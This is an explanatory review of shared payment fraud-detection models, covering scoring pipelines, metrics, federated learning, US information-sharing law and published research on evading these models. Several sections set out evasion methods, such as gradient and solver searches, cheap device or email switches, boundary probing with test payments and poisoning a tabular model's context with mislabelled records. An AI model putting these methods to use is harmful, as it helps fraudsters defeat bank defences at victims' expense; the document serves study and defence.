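# What shared fraud-detection models reveal, and how adversaries use it to evade them

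## How fraud-detection models work and why institutions share them

Payment fraud is the use of a card, account or payment system to take money by deception, such as buying goods with a stolen card number. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) puts global losses at $9.84 billion in 2011 and $32.39 billion in 2020. Banks, card networks and payment firms look for fraud with classifiers called fraud-detection models, which are trained on past transactions and give each new one a fraud score. Fraudsters seldom stay with one institution, but each bank holds only its own customers' records, so institutions have begun to train models together or use models that others have trained.

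Someone who can inspect a shared fraud-detection model, or submit transactions to it, may work out which transactions pass, whose records were in the training data, or what a member bank's business looks like. How much they learn depends on their kind of access and how many attempts they can make.

### From a payment to a score

Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to buy a $900 laptop from an online shop at two in the morning. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of an open online textbook, describes five layers of control for such a payment. The first layer, terminal checks, takes milliseconds and covers the card's status, its balance and spending limit, the number of attempts and, for a chip card, the PIN. The second layer is blocking rules, if-then statements that investigators write by hand and that use only the information in the payment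 request. One example denies any internet purchase from an unsecured website. In this design, a payment that passes both layers is approved before any trained model scores it, and the later layers serve mainly to block the card before the next purchase. Other systems compute the score first and refuse the payment if it is too high.

The system then combines the payment's raw features, such as its amount, time and merchant, with aggregated features, which are computed from the past transactions of a card, customer or merchant. One example is the number of purchases in the last hour. Aggregated features can outnumber raw ones. The demonstration models in the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-free metrics* use fifteen inputs, and only three (the amount, whether it is a weekend, whether it is night) describe the payment itself. The other twelve are the customer's number of purchases and average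 spending, and the shop terminal's number of transactions and fraud record, each over one, seven and thirty days.

The thief can change the amount and hour of a purchase at will, so these are called mutable features. They can change the customer's average spending over the past month only by making more purchases, and can avoid a terminal's fraud record only by going to a different shop. Lunghi and colleagues name this dependence on an account's past as one of the main differences between attacking a fraud detector and attacking an image classifier, where the attacker can usually alter any pixel.

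Scoring rules, which are also written by hand, use the enlarged record. In the Handbook's example, a purchase scores 0.95 if it comes less than an hour after another purchase on a different continent. Such rules catch only tricks that investigators already know and that show up in a few features. The trained model covers the rest by combining many features.

A common choice of model is a tree ensemble, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. A single tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests. It might test whether the amount exceeds $500, then whether the customer has made more than three purchases that day, and end in a leaf that holds a number. In a random forest, each tree learns from a different random sample of the data, and the score is the average of their outputs:

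p(x) = (T₁(x) + T₂(x) + … + T_M(x)) / M

Here x is the transaction, M the number of trees and T₁(x) the output of the first tree. If three trees put the laptop purchase at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, the forest's score is 0.4. Gradient boosting instead builds trees in sequence, training each one to correct the errors left by the earlier ones, then adds up their outputs and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. In both designs the score moves in steps. Raising the price from $510 to $890 changes nothing if no tree has a test between those values, while raising it from $499 to $501 can change the output of many trees at once.

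The system refuses a transaction that scores above a threshold, or sends it for review. Investigators can check only a few alerts a day. They call cardholders, label each alert as genuine or fraudulent, and block any card they suspect, and their labels feed back into the system. According to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Introduction*, automated scoring takes less than a second, while investigations can take days or weeks.

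Large payment firms have recently begun moving from one model per task to a single large model. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Builds One AI Model to Catch 85% More Fraud* describes a model from November 2026 that covers card payments, wires and US bank-to-bank transfers. It improved card fraud detection by up to 85.5% over the bank's task-specific models, and fraud detection on bank-to-bank transfers by 27.4%. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting business cash flow, reports that Visa trained a similar model, TREASURE, on six billion card transactions to predict each cardholder's next one. These models are built for reuse. In *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026), researchers at Ant International adapted an existing model to a new line of business, and it did 34.5% better on their business metric than the same architecture trained from scratch. If this also holds between firms, it gives them another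 reason to share model parameters.

### Why accuracy misleads

Fraud is rare. One widely used public dataset covers two days of card payments, and 492 of its 284,807 transactions (about 0.172%) are fraudulent, according to the tutorial site Machine Learning Mastery. The share is about 3.5% in another dataset, which the payment company Vesta supplied for a 2019 competition. A program that approved every payment would be right 99.8% of the time on the first dataset and 96.5% on the second, but it would catch no fraud.

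The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-based metrics* shows the problem with ten transactions. Two are frauds, with scores of 0.9 and 0.35. Eight are genuine, and the highest-scoring of them have 0.45 and 0.4. Three thresholds give three different detectors:

| Threshold | Frauds caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 of 2 | 0 | 80% | undefined | 0 | 0 |
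| 0.5 | 1 of 2 | 0 | 90% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 2 of 2 | 2 | 80% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 |

Precision is the share of flagged transactions that are frauds, and recall is the share of frauds that the system flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The detector that flags nothing has the same accuracy as the one that catches both frauds, but a lower F1. F1 doesn't distinguish the cautious detector at 0.5 from the eager one at 0.3, since both score 0.67. A bank that blocks cards automatically would probably prefer the cautious one, and a bank with spare investigators would probably prefer the eager one.

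PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, does not depend on a single threshold. It averages the precision measured at each step as the threshold is lowered, weighting each value by the gain in recall at that step. In the example, recall rises to 0.5 at a precision of 1 and then to 1 at a precision of 0.5, so PR-AUC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Random guessing gets a PR-AUC equal to the fraud rate, here 0.2. On the two public datasets that baseline is about 0.002 and 0.035, so the same PR-AUC means different things on each.

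Many papers instead use ROC-AUC, the area under the curve of recall against the share of genuine payments flagged by mistake. It can mislead when fraud is rare, because most of that curve covers false-alarm rates that no bank could handle. The Handbook estimates that investigators at a real institution can check about 0.1% of transactions. In its comparison, a decision tree of unlimited depth scored higher than a tree of depth two on ROC-AUC (0.788 against 0.763) but much lower on precision and recall (0.309 against 0.496).

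### Why institutions pool what they know

The rarity of fraud is also the best argument for sharing. A bank that has seen few frauds has few examples to learn from, and none of a scheme that has so far hit only other banks. Archer and Szocs write in *Fighting Fraud with Federated Learning* that when one bank tightens its controls, criminals move to smaller banks, fintechs and payment firms with weaker ones. Both work for Jaywing, a British firm with an interest in the idea. Since 2004 it has run a syndicate in which major banks pooled data on fraudulent applications. Privacy law and commercial caution now make it difficult to put customer records in one place like this.

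Federated learning is the usual answer. Institutions exchange model updates and keep their records. Dave and Santhanagopalan (2024), in *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech*, set out the cycle for Swift, the cooperative whose network carries payment messages between more than 11,500 institutions. Swift's server sends a copy of an anomaly-detection model to each bank. Each bank trains its copy on its own transactions and returns the changed parameters, and the server combines them into a new global model. The standard way to combine them, federated averaging, takes a mean weighted by the number of records:

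w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n_Kw_K) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K)

where w₁ is the set of parameters that the first bank sends back, n₁ is its number of records and K is the number of banks. The server sends w out again and the next round begins.

Swift tested this with 13 institutions, among them ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo, using ten million artificial transactions. Swift (2025) announced in September 2025 that the joint model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on a single institution's data. The announcement does not include the detection rates or the number of false alarms, and doubling a low rate would mean much less than doubling a high one. Swift said it would recruit more participants and then run a second phase on real transactions. A companion page published the same day (Swift, 2025) repeats the plan without giving a date, and no results from the second phase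 appear to have come out by early December 2026.

In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026), researchers from NVIDIA, J.P. Morgan, BNY, Royal Bank of Canada and the security firm DeepTempo simulated five banks. Each bank had 200,000 artificial transactions and a fraud rate between 0.50% and 0.60%. FLARE is NVIDIA's software for federated learning. The researchers planted four types of fraud: a mismatch between a customer's address and the cell tower in use, a large payment from a brand-new account, the sudden revival of a dormant account, and a burst of activity. No bank had all four types in its training data.

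After 20 rounds of federated averaging, the joint model reached a mean F1 of 0.903. Models that the banks trained alone averaged 0.643, and a model trained on the pooled data reached 0.925. Banks scored above 0.94 on fraud types missing from their own records. Most of the gain came within three to five rounds.

The experiment's set-up explains much of the gap between 0.643 and 0.903. The mean covers all the fraud types, so a bank training alone was scored on types it had never seen, and those types followed clean rules that a small network can learn quickly. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that real banks have overlapping fraud types and very unequal volumes. They also assumed that every participant was honest. Still, the experiment shows that the joint model can carry knowledge of a fraud type from one bank to another, which is the main thing banks want from it.

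Unlike many practitioners, Roth and colleagues used a neural network with three small layers, because its parameters are continuous numbers that a server can average. The tests in one decision tree do not correspond to those in another, so a bank that relies on tree ensembles cannot directly use its existing model in federated averaging.

### What the law lets American banks share

In the United States, Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act gives financial institutions a safe harbour from civil liability when they voluntarily exchange information about possible money laundering or terrorist activity. On 12 June 2026, the U.S. Treasury announced that its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) had clarified that this covers suspected fraud. Sidley's *Beyond AML* explains that fraud qualifies because mail, wire and bank fraud are among the crimes whose proceeds count as laundered money.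 A bank does not need to identify specific proceeds before it shares information.

Banks may exchange a wide range of material in real time, including transaction details, surveillance video, IP addresses, device identifiers, decisions to open or close accounts, and alerts from monitoring systems. They may not share suspicious activity reports, the confidential filings they make to the government. The protection does not cover foreign affiliates unless they qualify as financial institutions under the rule. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance Clarifying Fraud-Related Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)* (2026) also states that participation remains voluntary.

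It is unclear how firm this legal basis is. Clyde & Co's *FinCEN Issues New Guidance on Section 314(b) Information Sharing* (2026) points out that the Act and its rules name only terrorism and money laundering, so the extension to fraud rests on the agency's interpretation. No court has tested that interpretation. *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* (Pape, 2026) reports that the Bank Policy Institute, a banking trade group, wants Congress to write the protection into law. Trained models are also missing from the list. The safe harbour concerns information about suspected activity, whereas a model's training data consists almost entirely of payments by customers nobody suspects. It seems to be an open question whether the protection would extend to a model's parameters.

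### Five forms of sharing

An institution can publish a model's parameters for anyone to download, or share them under contract with only the members of a consortium. Federated training also involves exchanging updates while the model is learning, and the members usually end up with the parameters too. In Swift's design, as Dave and Santhanagopalan describe it, each bank receives the finished model with its learned weights and runs it locally. Federated learning therefore lets each institution keep its records in-house, but it does not keep the model secret from the members.

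With a scoring service, the operator keeps the model, and a client sends the details of a transaction and gets back a score. Feedzai (2026) opened one such service to banks of all sizes in June, drawing on a network that handles $9 trillion in transactions, and said that some uses need as few as 15 data fields. The company claims that the service detects four times more fraud than traditional rules, but this is little evidence of how it would compare with a bank's own trained model.

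Banks can also share information without a model, by telling one another which accounts look suspicious or letting others check an account against their own information. Swift's trial tested this kind of sharing separately from the federated model, with participants verifying intelligence on suspicious accounts in real time. The June guidance fits this form of sharing best.

### Who might exploit a shared model

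An adversary may be after the decision boundary, which is the line between transactions that score below the threshold and those that score above it. A fraudster who knows where it runs can keep frauds on the safe side. Another target is the training records, the payments of actual people. Facts about an institution are a third, such as its fraud rate or the make-up of its customers, and these can leak even when no individual record does. Four adversaries come up most often:

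| Adversary | Position | Likely aim |
|---|---|---|
| Outside fraudster | Makes payments and sees approvals, refusals and blocked cards | The decision boundary |
| Insider at a member institution | Can reach the member's copy of the model, or its scores | The decision boundary, to use or sell; other members' records |
| Competitor | Belongs to the same consortium or buys the same service | Facts about a rival's business; a copy of the model |
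| Curious coordinator | Runs the training server correctly but studies the updates that arrive | Training records; facts about the bank behind each update |

Banks can reduce the coordinator's advantage with secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the server compute the combined update without learning what each bank contributed. Swift's design includes it. A member could also sabotage the joint model by sending false updates, which researchers call poisoning. Lunghi and colleagues think outside fraudsters could hardly do this because they would have to inject so many transactions. A member of a federation could do it much more easily, but the FLARE study did not test this.

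### Levels of access and kinds of budget

White-box access means the adversary has the model's parameters. With score access, the adversary can submit inputs and see their numerical scores. With label-only access, the adversary sees only whether the system accepted or refused an input. Real cases fall in between, and Lunghi and colleagues use the term grey box for an adversary who knows, for example, the model's type but not its weights. The form of sharing largely determines who gets which kind of access. Published parameters give everyone white-box access, a consortium's model gives it to each member, and a scoring service gives its clients score access. A thief at an online checkout normally has label-only access, and even the label can be unclear, because in the Handbook's pipeline a card may still be blocked after a payment is approved.

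Budgets limit what an adversary can do with that access. The query budget is the number of inputs the adversary can submit before running out of money, cards or time. Flagged queries, those the detector marks as fraud, are worth counting separately because the attacker may lose a card or an account with each one. Lunghi and colleagues describe a crude attack in which a fraudster with many stolen cards makes payments to learn what kinds of payments the model classifies as genuine, and loses some of the cards in the process. The change budget limits how far, or at what cost, the attacker may alter a transaction. For example, a thief who wants a $900 laptop gains little from cutting the purchase to $5 to avoid detection.

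The defender sets the privacy budget, epsilon, which in differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what a model's owner releases. A smaller epsilon gives stronger protection but reduces accuracy. When Roth and colleagues trained their federated model for 100 rounds, its mean F1 was 0.920 without differential privacy, 0.879 at an epsilon of 10 and 0.791 at an epsilon of 1.

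Fraudsters with more access to a model are constrained by fewer budgets. An outsider with label-only access must make a real transaction for every query and loses a card on many of the flagged ones. An insider who copies the parameters can run the model privately as often as they like without risking a flag, so only the change budget still constrains their frauds.

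## Evading a fraud model whose parameters are known

In evasion, an attacker alters a planned fraud until its score falls below the threshold. An insider with a private copy of the model is limited only by which changes are possible and how much they cost.

### The cheapest change that passes

A model with three features is small enough to evade by hand. It adds 0.004 to the score for each dollar, 1.2 for a foreign address and 0.8 for each purchase on the card in the last hour:

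score = 0.004 × amount + 1.2 × foreign address + 0.8 × recent purchases

The threshold is 3. A $400 payment with a foreign address and one recent purchase scores 1.6 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 3.6, so the bank refuses it. Lowering the amount by a little over $150 cuts the score by just over 0.6, and the payment goes through. Waiting an hour also works, because the earlier purchase no longer counts and the score falls to 2.8. The fraudster can calculate from the parameters how far each change moves the score, but not which change is better, because that depends on how much an hour's delay matters when the stolen card may stop working at any moment.

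Splitting the payment in two does not work here. The first $200 payment scores 2.8 and passes, but it then counts as a recent purchase, so the second scores 3.6, the same as the original payment. Aggregated features thus make a fraudster's earlier payments affect the scores of later ones. The payment experiments described below leave this effect out.

In general, the fraudster's problem is to

minimise c(x, x′) subject to f(x′) < t and x′ in F(x)

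where x is the planned transaction, x′ the altered one, c the cost of getting from one to the other, f the fraud score and t the threshold. F(x) is the set of altered transactions that the fraudster could actually make.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described an early form of this problem for spam filters. They assigned a cost to changing each feature, looked for the lowest-cost set of changes that would get a message past the filter, and assumed that the spammer gives up if that set costs more than a delivered message is worth. Their filter added up one contribution per feature, much like the three-feature model above. Finding the lowest-cost set is still NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly, but rounding the contributions makes it manageable.

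Most of the difficulty with payments comes from F(x). *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies and describes three kinds of rule that an altered record must obey. Mutability rules specify which features an attacker cannot change, such as date of birth. Structural rules require each value to be valid, so an age must be a whole number and a card must belong to one network. Dependency rules require features to be consistent, so total debt must equal mortgage debt plus card debt.

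Many studies also replace the cost c with a limit borrowed from research on images. The attacker may change every mutable feature, but none by more than a fixed amount, usually a fraction of that feature's standard deviation. This limit keeps changes to a photograph invisible, but it doesn't ensure that changes to a payment go unnoticed or measure what they cost the fraudster.

### Searching a neural network

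A neural network's score changes smoothly with its inputs, so an attacker with the parameters can compute its gradient: how fast the score would rise or fall if each input moved slightly. In the three-feature model the gradient is the same everywhere (0.004, 1.2 and 0.8). In a neural network it varies from place to place, so the attacker takes short steps and recomputes it after each one. The standard method, projected gradient descent, repeats the update

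x′ ← P(x′ − η × sign(g))

where g is the gradient of the fraud score, η the step size and sign(g) the direction in which each feature raises the score. P is the projection, which pulls any feature that has moved too far back inside the change budget.

Applying this method to a payment produces invalid records, such as one whose card is nine-tenths Visa and one-tenth Mastercard. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called CAPGD that addresses this problem. It turns each rule for a valid record into a penalty that grows as the record breaks the rule, so the gradient also points away from invalid records. After each step, CAPGD repairs the record to make it valid again. It also adjusts the step size during the attack.

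Gradient steps can get stuck, so a stronger attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first and then a slower search called MOEVA. MOEVA is a genetic algorithm that needs only the model's scores. It keeps a population of altered records and, over many rounds, recombines and mutates those that do best at causing a wrong prediction, staying close to the original record and breaking no rules.

### Searching a tree ensemble

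Gradient methods do not work directly on a tree ensemble because its score changes in steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no direction. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, showed that an attacker can evade such a model without gradients. The score changes only when a feature crosses a threshold that a tree tests, so the attacker has finitely many cases to consider. The attacker need only move a feature just past a threshold that helps.

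Kantchelian and colleagues' exact method uses a mixed-integer solver, a general program for optimising over yes-or-no choices. Each test in the ensemble becomes a yes-or-no variable, and each leaf gets a variable that marks whether it is in use. Constraints keep the test answers consistent (an amount below $500 is also below $700), put exactly one leaf per tree in use, and require the leaves' total to fall on the other side of the threshold. The solver then finds the closest record that meets these constraints. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding any input that gets a given decision from a tree ensemble is NP-complete, so some ensembles will be too hard for any solver, but the ordinary ones they trained were not.

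They also gave a faster, approximate method that repeatedly changes whichever single feature helps most until the decision flips. It finds that feature by passing through each tree once and recording which leaves can be reached by altering one value.

One study trained seven kinds of model to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, then tried to evade each one using 100 images that every model had classified correctly. The boosted trees and the random forest had error rates of only 0.25% and 0.20% on the test images, yet they were the easiest to evade by all four measures of how much an image had to change. This ranking may not hold for fraud, where an attacker has far less freedom to alter the inputs than with the 784 pixels of an image.

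Score-based searches work on any model. One of them, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help.

### How many attacks survive the rules

*FraudBench*, a benchmark published by Zeng, Bi and colleagues in August 2026, measured how much the rules change the result. It used four public datasets. The two-day card dataset and IEEE-CIS, which the payment company Vesta supplied, are the collections of real payments described earlier. Sparkov contains simulated card payments. The fourth, from the lending platform Lending Club, covers loan defaults, not payment fraud, but it has clear rules and separates what a borrower states from what the lender already knows. The researchers took a tenth of each dataset and kept a fifth of that for testing, about 26,800 loans and 11,800 IEEE-CIS payments.

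They tested three model families: a small neural network, XGBoost (a widely used form of gradient-boosted trees) and an ensemble that averages the scores of those two and a logistic regression. Their main comparison used CAPGD on the undefended neural network, with ten steps and a change budget of 0.1. They ran the same attack under several protocols:

- **Unconstrained:** the attack ignores the rules.
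- **Filtered:** the same attack, but the researchers throw away every record that breaks a rule.
- **Repaired:** the attack fixes the record after each step.
- **Repaired and frozen:** the attack also leaves immutable features alone.

The attack looked very effective when it ignored the rules. PR-AUC fell from 0.433 to 0.075 on IEEE-CIS, from 0.626 to 0.005 on Sparkov and from 0.308 to 0.105 on the loans. When one loan in five defaults, 0.105 is close to the lowest possible value, so the model ranked nearly every defaulter as safer than nearly every good borrower.

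Few of these attacks would have worked on a real system. The table gives the number of test records, averaged over three runs, whose altered version obeyed every rule and received a different decision.

| Dataset | Fraud or default rate | Filtered | Repaired | Repaired and frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 20.0% | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS payments | 3.5% | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
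| Sparkov simulated payments | 0.6% | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| Two-day card dataset | 0.17% | 0.0 | not run | not run |

On the loans, the main obstacle was a dependency rule. A loan's monthly instalment follows from the amount, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months n:

instalment = amount × r(1 + r)ⁿ / ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

A $10,000 loan at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332.14. An attack that lowers the amount to $9,000 without changing the instalment produces an impossible loan. The repair step corrects the instalment to $298.93 so the attack can continue. An auditor who only filtered out impossible loans would have found 3.7 successes and might have called the model safe. An attacker who repairs them during the attack finds hundreds of times as many successes with the same change budget.

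Freezing immutable features had opposite effects on the two main datasets. On the loans, the repaired attack changed about 2,830 decisions, of which 73% were legal. Freezing left the total almost unchanged and made every one legal, because the attack could succeed by changing only what borrowers themselves supply, such as the amount, income, purpose and term, without touching the credit-bureau fields. On IEEE-CIS, the repaired attack changed about 200 decisions, and freezing cut that to four, because the attack had relied on Vesta's internal features, which a fraudster cannot set. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the attack's success depends on the overlap between the features an attacker can change and those that drive the prediction.

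The counts include decisions that changed in either direction, so some are genuine payments or sound loans that the model began to flag, which doesn't help a fraudster. The change budget also rules out some of the most obvious tricks. A category such as card type is stored as a row of zeros and a single one. If an attack can move each entry by only 0.1, and the repair step then sets the largest entry to one and the rest to zero, the card type always returns to what it was. The 4.3 on IEEE-CIS therefore seems to exclude any fraudster who switches card, device or email address.

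Results for trees are more limited because CAPGD cannot run on XGBoost. Zeng and colleagues attacked it with Square Attack, but only in the unconstrained and filtered versions. Under the unconstrained attack, XGBoost's PR-AUC on IEEE-CIS fell to 0.037, about the level of random guessing, while the neural network kept 0.109. After filtering, the order reversed, with 0.548 for XGBoost and 0.432 for the network, so a bank choosing between them would pick a different model depending on the protocol. On the loans, the unconstrained attack changed 290.3 of XGBoost's decisions and 2,797.3 of the network's. *FraudBench* does not show how many legal attacks a careful adversary would find against XGBoost, though trees are a common choice for fraud detection.

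Zeng and colleagues list other limits. Three runs are few for the two-day card dataset, because its test portion held only about ten frauds. Their change budget is a stress test and does not represent an attacker's costs. They also treated each record as independent, so altering one payment did not change the aggregated features of the next.

### Attackers who count the money

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, returned to the idea of prices. They ask whether changing a payment from $200 to $201 is imperceptible, or changing the device from an Android phone to an iPhone, and argue that neither question matters. What matters is how much the change costs and how much the fraud brings in. The attacker's profit, which they call utility, is

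u = g(x′) − c(x, x′)

where g is the gain, here the amount of the transaction. An attacker may have a fixed budget for each attempt, or may accept any cost that leaves enough profit.

On IEEE-CIS, the attacker could change three things, each with an assigned price: $0.10 for a different device type, $0.20 for a different email domain and about $20, the going rate on illicit markets at the time, for a different type of payment card. The attacker could not change the transaction amount.

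Their search is greedy: at each step it considers every available single change and makes the one that lowers the fraud score most per dollar. Suppose that a domestic address costs $30 in the three-feature model. It would lower the score by 1.2, or 0.04 per dollar, while cutting the payment lowers it by only 0.004 per dollar, so the search would choose the address and stop at a score of 2.4. A greedy search can miss the cheapest combination of changes, but in their tests the median attack cost no more than the true minimum. The average attack cost 1.8 times the minimum, and a few cost over 100 times the minimum. Because the method uses only scores, it works on trees as well as neural networks.

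Kireev and colleagues tested logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees and TabNet, a neural network for tables. Averaged over the three models, attacks succeeded 45.3% of the time with a $10 budget and 56.6% with $30. A $10 budget cannot buy a new card, so the attacks at that budget succeeded through the device and email changes alone, which cost cents. Against TabNet, close to 100% of attacks succeeded, with an average profit of $125. The success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower, but that model was also a poor classifier, with an accuracy of 62%.

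The contrast with *FraudBench*'s 4.3 valid attacks on the same dataset is large. The models and samples differ, but the change budgets probably explain much of the gap. Zeng and colleagues allowed tiny movements in many numerical features, whereas Kireev and colleagues allowed complete switches in three categories. Real fraudsters can plainly make such switches. But Kireev and colleagues assumed that the three features vary independently and that a switch leaves every other feature unchanged. The 10-cent change would be much less useful against a bank that also checks whether a device has been seen on the account before.

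### Training on the attacks

The most widely studied defence, adversarial training, puts attacks into the training data. For each training record, the developer searches for the allowed change that hurts the model most, then adjusts the parameters w to reduce the error on that altered record:

minimise over w the average of [ max over allowed x′ of loss(w, x′, y) ]

Here y is the true label, fraud or genuine. The model learns to give less weight to features that an attacker can easily move.

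In *FraudBench*, adversarial training raised the neural network's PR-AUC under the repaired and frozen attack from 0.105 to 0.316 on the loans, from 0.412 to 0.453 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.501 to 0.577 on Sparkov. The loan result is slightly better than the 0.308 the undefended network scored without an attack. On the two-day card dataset, where the attack was unconstrained, the defence did not help (0.580 against 0.598).

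Zeng and colleagues also tried clipping any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. This had no effect on the loan dataset and worsened results on the others, which is unsurprising because the attack changes each value by at most 0.1.

Zeng and colleagues measured the gains from adversarial training by training and testing with the same kind of attack at the same strength. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the training and test attacks differ, using Lending Club data, three model families, and attacks that change only features an applicant controls. A model trained against one gradient attack also resisted other gradient attacks, but it gained little protection against random corruption of the inputs. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most even protection and kept the model's performance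 on unaltered applications. An adversary with the parameters can choose an attack that the developer left out, so a test against a single attack overstates the protection.

Kantchelian and colleagues had encountered a version of this ten years earlier. They added attacked images to the training data at each round of boosting, more than 11 million over 1,000 rounds, and allowed each attack to change up to 28 pixels. The resulting model was the hardest of all to evade by changing a few pixels, and its accuracy did not fall. But it was easier to evade than the original by making small changes to many pixels.

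Kireev and colleagues compared adversarial training with the much cruder defence of deleting every feature that the attacker can change, which makes the attacks they modelled impossible. Deletion reduced accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5% on IEEE-CIS and from 68.0% to 55.6% on a dataset of home-loan applications, where guessing gets about 50%. On a dataset of Twitter bots, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, so there was no reason to use a more elaborate defence. Adversarial training is worthwhile only if it keeps more accuracy than deletion does, and on IEEE-CIS, training against an attacker with $30 to spend did not.

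Training against attackers with a fixed budget protects a $20 payment as strongly as a $2,000 one. On the home loans, this did little against attackers who spend in proportion to the gain, and at one setting it increased their profit. Kireev and colleagues did better by giving each training record its own budget, based on what the fraud would be worth. This worked about as well as fixed-budget training against fixed-budget attackers, so they recommend it when the defender does not know which kind to expect. But the defender still has to estimate the attacker's prices, such as those for stolen cards or SIM cards. An overestimate leaves the model vulnerable, and the estimates go out of date.

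### Models that learn from examples in the input

Newer models called tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICL, may need a different defence. They are neural networks pretrained on large numbers of artificial tables. A bank would give the model several thousand labelled records, called the context, along with each new payment, and the model would infer patterns of fraud from those records without being retrained on the bank's payments.

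Djilani and colleagues attacked two of these models and seven conventional ones, assuming that the adversary had both the parameters and the context. Their change budget was 0.5, five times that of *FraudBench*. The table shows recall, the percentage of bad loans flagged, for some of the models on Lending Club data. The attack is CAA, and the last two columns show the model after adversarial training.

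| Model | No attack | Under attack | Hardened, no attack | Hardened, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 (foundation model) | 59.7 | 9.0 | 60.4 | 41.2 |
| TabICL (foundation model) | 59.6 | 10.2 | 60.3 | 39.6 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 | 10.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Random forest | 64.6 | 27.5 | not tested | not tested |
| TabTransformer (neural network) | 70.2 | 5.6 | 74.5 | 69.9 |
| STG (neural network) | 66.0 | 52.6 | 16.7 | 13.4 |

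The foundation models without defences did about as badly as XGBoost and worse than the random forest. Among the conventional networks, STG resisted attacks well without any defence, but adversarial training left it with a recall of 16.7% even without an attack.

To harden the foundation models, Djilani and colleagues left the parameters unchanged and replaced records in the context with attacked versions that kept their correct labels. This raised TabPFNv2's recall under attack from 9.0% to 41.2%, while retraining its parameters on attacks raised it to only 12.0%. Precision on unaltered data barely changed (33.9% before, 33.4% after), so the gain did not come from just flagging more loans. As with other models, the protection depended on the attack used in training. When the researchers built the context with CAPGD, which takes less computation, TabPFNv2's recall against CAA reached only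 14.7%.

Some evidence favours the foundation models. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that TabPFN kept a lead over XGBoost, averaged across 49 datasets, under each of eight kinds of disturbance. But those disturbances include padding the data with noise and transforming its features, which is different from searching for a permitted change that gets one particular record past the model.

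An attacker can also target the context itself. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested the more recent TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL on network intrusion data. They planted ten records in a context of 2,000, each with a fixed pattern and a false "benign" label. Malicious traffic with the same pattern then evaded detection 95.9% of the time with TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7% of the time with TabICL, while accuracy on ordinary traffic hardly changed. Some features in the pattern were set ten standard deviations from the mean, so a simple range check would probably catch it. Still, if several banks pooled their labelled records to form a context, any of them could plant such records without access to the model's parameters.

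## Evading a fraud model by testing transactions against it

An outside fraudster has no copy of the parameters to search in private, but can submit payments and see which ones the bank accepts. Even this label-only access can reveal a good deal about a simple model. In the three-feature model from the previous section, a payment with a foreign address and one recent purchase passes if it is under $250. With a domestic address, the limit rises to $550. By finding both limits, the fraudster learns that a foreign address counts as much as $300 of extra spending. That $300 is the ratio of two of the model's parameters (1.2 / 0.004).

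But finding each limit takes a series of payments, and the bank may refuse some and block the cards. Whether an outsider can evade a model therefore depends on how many tests the search takes and how many the detector flags.

### Finding a nearly cheapest payment that passes

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, turned this search into a mathematical problem. Dalvi and colleagues had assumed a spammer who knew the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek's attacker knows which features the classifier uses but not its parameters. The attacker starts with one input that the classifier flags and one that it accepts, can submit any other input, and sees only the decision. Each input has a cost that grows with its distance from x*, the input the attacker would most like to use:

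cost(x) = a₁|x₁ − x₁*| + a₂|x₂ − x₂*| + … + aₙ|xₙ − xₙ*|

Here a₁ is the cost of changing the first feature by one unit, and n is the number of features. The attacker succeeds by finding an accepted input whose cost is at most k times the lowest cost of any accepted input. The number of queries must also be polynomial, meaning that doubling the number of features multiplies the queries by at most a fixed factor.

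For linear classifiers, which add up one contribution per feature, Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can get as close to the lowest-cost evasion as they like when the features are continuous. The attacker starts with a flagged input and changes its features one at a time to match an accepted one until the decision flips, which shows that the last feature changed affects the score. The attacker adjusts that feature until the input is almost exactly on the boundary, moves it a fixed distance back into the accepted region, and then measures how far each other feature must move before the classifier flags the input. A feature that needs only a small move has a large weight. Because both the score and the cost are sums over the features, the lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature that lowers the score most per unit of cost.

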